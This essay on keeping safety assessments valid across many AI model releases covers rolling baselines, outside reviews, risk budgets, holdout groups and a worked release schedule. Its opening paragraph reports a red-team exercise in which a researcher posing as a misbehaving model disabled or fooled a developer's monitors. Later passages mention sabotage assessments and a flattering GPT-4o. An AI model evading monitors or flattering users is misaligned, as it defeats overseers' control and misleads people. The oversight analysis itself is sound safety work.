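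A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring by spending weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. A clean record is therefore more reassuring if a model has to write out its plans where monitors can read them.

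The new model must also resemble the old ones for their records to be useful evidence about it. Mythos 5's record is better evidence about Model 2 than Opus 4.6's is, because the step from Mythos 5 was much smaller. But Mythos 5's record was short. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive says the company made Mythos-class models generally available in June, so by 15 July they had been in wide public use for about six weeks at most.

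A developer is using a rolling baseline when it approves a model mainly because earlier models did well, then counts that model as evidence for the next one. If each such inference has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, five in a row will all be right only 77 percent of the time. The developer can keep errors from building up by testing each model directly and by running new tests on old models it once considered safe. If an old model fails, the developer should reconsider every later approval that relied on it.

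### Outside reviewers who see the whole series

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's reasoning still holds after many changes. METR favours periodic assessments of a whole company over reviews of single models. Company-wide assessments can include models a company never releases and weaknesses that affect several models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

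METR has also reviewed a series of Anthropic's own assessments. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions and published both reviews with a list of differences. It did the same in May for the automated-research section of February's Risk Report, so readers can see which objections led to changes in each case.

METR published separate reviews of two sections of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. In a heading, thezvi summarizes METR's view of the Risk Report as questioning the methodology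 but affirming that the risk is low.

METR had access to extensive non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, but readers can't check.

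Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report. Since Anthropic now considers the threshold met, its next heavily redacted report will probably need an outside review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they still depend on the company for access, and a short review may leave them little time to look for problems the company has missed.

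### A full review after enough change or enough time

A developer can also schedule full reviews by how much has changed. Anthropic's former fourfold rule worked this way, and the FDA requires device manufacturers to count changes since the last clearance. This saves expensive tests for when they are most likely to matter, but the developer needs a measure of change that reflects the danger. If one update makes a model 3 points worse and the next makes it 3 points better, the net change is zero, even if the model now behaves very differently. Adding the sizes of the two changes gives 6 points instead. This method catches more of these cases but leads to more reviews.

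Another option is to specify in advance which later models an assessment will cover, as a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) did. Claude Opus 4.1 met the report's conditions, so the existing argument applied to that model, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them. This lets a developer release similar models quickly without having to decide afterwards whether a change was small. But the developer may choose the wrong conditions. For instance, if they limit a model's general ability but not its tools, a much more dangerous version could still qualify.

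Approvals that expire also cover changes nobody measures, such as users finding better ways to misuse an old model. The European Union limits medical-device certificates to five years, and its AI code of practice generally requires developers to update the safety report on their most capable models every six months. But a company with ten models in use and six-month approvals would have to complete 20 renewals a year, and might start treating them as a formality.

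An expiry date also works only if somebody is prepared to withdraw the product. In 2023 the European Union extended many older medical device certificates because inspection bodies couldn't process the renewals in time and hospitals might have run short of equipment. An AI developer would face similar pressure if thousands of businesses depended on a model whose approval was about to lapse. If the model's weights are public, letting the approval expire won't stop anyone from using it.

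### Risk budgets and automatic responses

A risk budget sets a limit for the total and subtracts the estimated risk of each change. If the budget is $B$ and each change adds $r_i$, the developer can keep making changes as long as

$$\sum_i r_i \le B$$

American nuclear regulators come close to this when they track the cumulative effect of licence changes against a guideline for total risk. The statistical rules described earlier treat the chance of approving a bad update similarly. None of the AI developers' frameworks discussed above sets such a budget for catastrophic risk.

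*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes an error budget for online services. If a team promises that its service will handle 99.9 percent of requests correctly over a set period, the budget is the 0.1 percent that can fail. Once failures use up the budget, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again.

This works because the engineers can count failures after they happen. For catastrophes, a developer would have to estimate in advance how much of the risk budget each change uses, and every team would have a reason to keep its estimate low. If each estimate is only 80 percent of the true risk, a budget of 10 units will allow 12.5 units of actual risk. Teams may also compete for what remains of the budget, and a trivial feature released in January could leave too little for a valuable one in November. A developer could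 restore part of the budget when safeguards improve, but it should require as much evidence for doing so as for a claim that a new feature is safe.

A developer can also decide in advance how it will respond as total risk grows. With a limit of 10 points, it might require a risk-reduction plan above 7, allow only repairs above 9, and restore an older version above 10. The developer then doesn't have to argue at every step about whether the latest change is serious enough to act on. However, a false alarm can automatically stop useful releases, so the lowest levels should trigger minor responses, such as further tests.

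The response levels also need a fixed reference. American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. If the index fell 6 percent every day for ten days, it would lose 46 percent of its value without triggering a halt. A daily reference makes sense for a rule meant to interrupt sudden panics, but a safety policy that compared each version only with the previous one would miss gradual decline.

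A company can also rewrite its response levels. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. If he is right, the written levels will affect what companies do but won't reliably bind them. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would make the levels more binding, but slower to correct when they are wrong.

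### Keeping an old version for comparison

Web companies often keep a small, randomly chosen "holdout group" of users on an old version of a product for months. An AI developer could do the same. If people who use the latest model become more dependent on it over a year, and people kept on last January's model don't, the updates are a likely cause. If both groups change equally, something else is probably responsible. A long comparison like this might have shown effects that OpenAI's brief A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o could not.

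To compare users of the old and new models, developers have to keep the old model running, and its users miss out on improvements. They may also miss safety fixes, so the developer has to decide whether to give everyone the urgent ones, which would make the old version less useful as a comparison. Users can also switch to another company's chatbot or encounter material that the new model wrote, so the two groups may become more alike over time.

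A holdout group is also too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a product has 10 million users, 1 percent of them keep the old model, and updates raise the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 3 cases per 100,000 users. The 100,000 people who keep the old model would be expected to have about one case. Even if the old model were as dangerous as the new one, they would have one case or none about 20 percent of the time, so seeing one case would be only weak evidence that the updates increased the harm.

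For rare or dangerous behaviour, it is better to keep the old model without giving it to users. The developer can then run every new test on both the old model and its successors. Comparing the results shows whether a worse score comes from a change in the model or in the test, but not how the model affects people over months of use.

### One year with six releases

Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months and uses the same kind of risk score as in the earlier example. The developer runs a quick check on each version before release. No version may add more than 3 points to the score, and the total may not exceed 10. At the end of June and December, the developer runs slower tests on the whole system and corrects the recorded total.

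| Release | Increase in quick check | Step review: limit 3 | Recorded total | Fixed limit: 10 | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | pass | 2 | pass | – |
| March, first attempt | 4 | stop | would be 6 | pass | – |
| March, repaired | 1 | pass | 3 | pass | – |
| May | 2 | pass | 5 | pass | June: the real increase was 4, so the total is 7 |
| July | 2 | pass | 9 | pass | – |
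| September, first attempt | 2 | pass | would be 11 | stop | – |
| September, repaired | 0.5 | pass | 9.5 | pass | – |
| November | 0.5 | pass | 10 | pass | December: a disabled filter has added 2, so the total is 12 |

Step review stops the first March version, which the fixed limit would have allowed. The fixed limit stops the first September version, but only because the June review corrected the total. Without that correction, the developer would have recorded a total of 9 and released a version whose real total was 11.

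The periodic review catches the May release only after people have used it for about a month. That release would have failed step review if the quick check had measured it correctly. In December, the review finds that somebody disabled a filter on one platform in October. No release caused this, so neither of the other checks could detect it, and the system has been over its limit for weeks.

If a quick check takes one week of staff time and a full review takes six, the eight quick checks and two full reviews take 20 weeks. Fully reviewing all eight versions would take 48. The developer could catch the May problem before release by also requiring a full review whenever the quick checks since the last one add up to more than 4 points. The January, March and May checks add up to 5, so the May version would trigger a full review, which would reveal the increase of 4. To catch the disabled filter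 before December, the developer would have to treat any change to a safeguard as an increment that needs its own review, even when the model stays the same.
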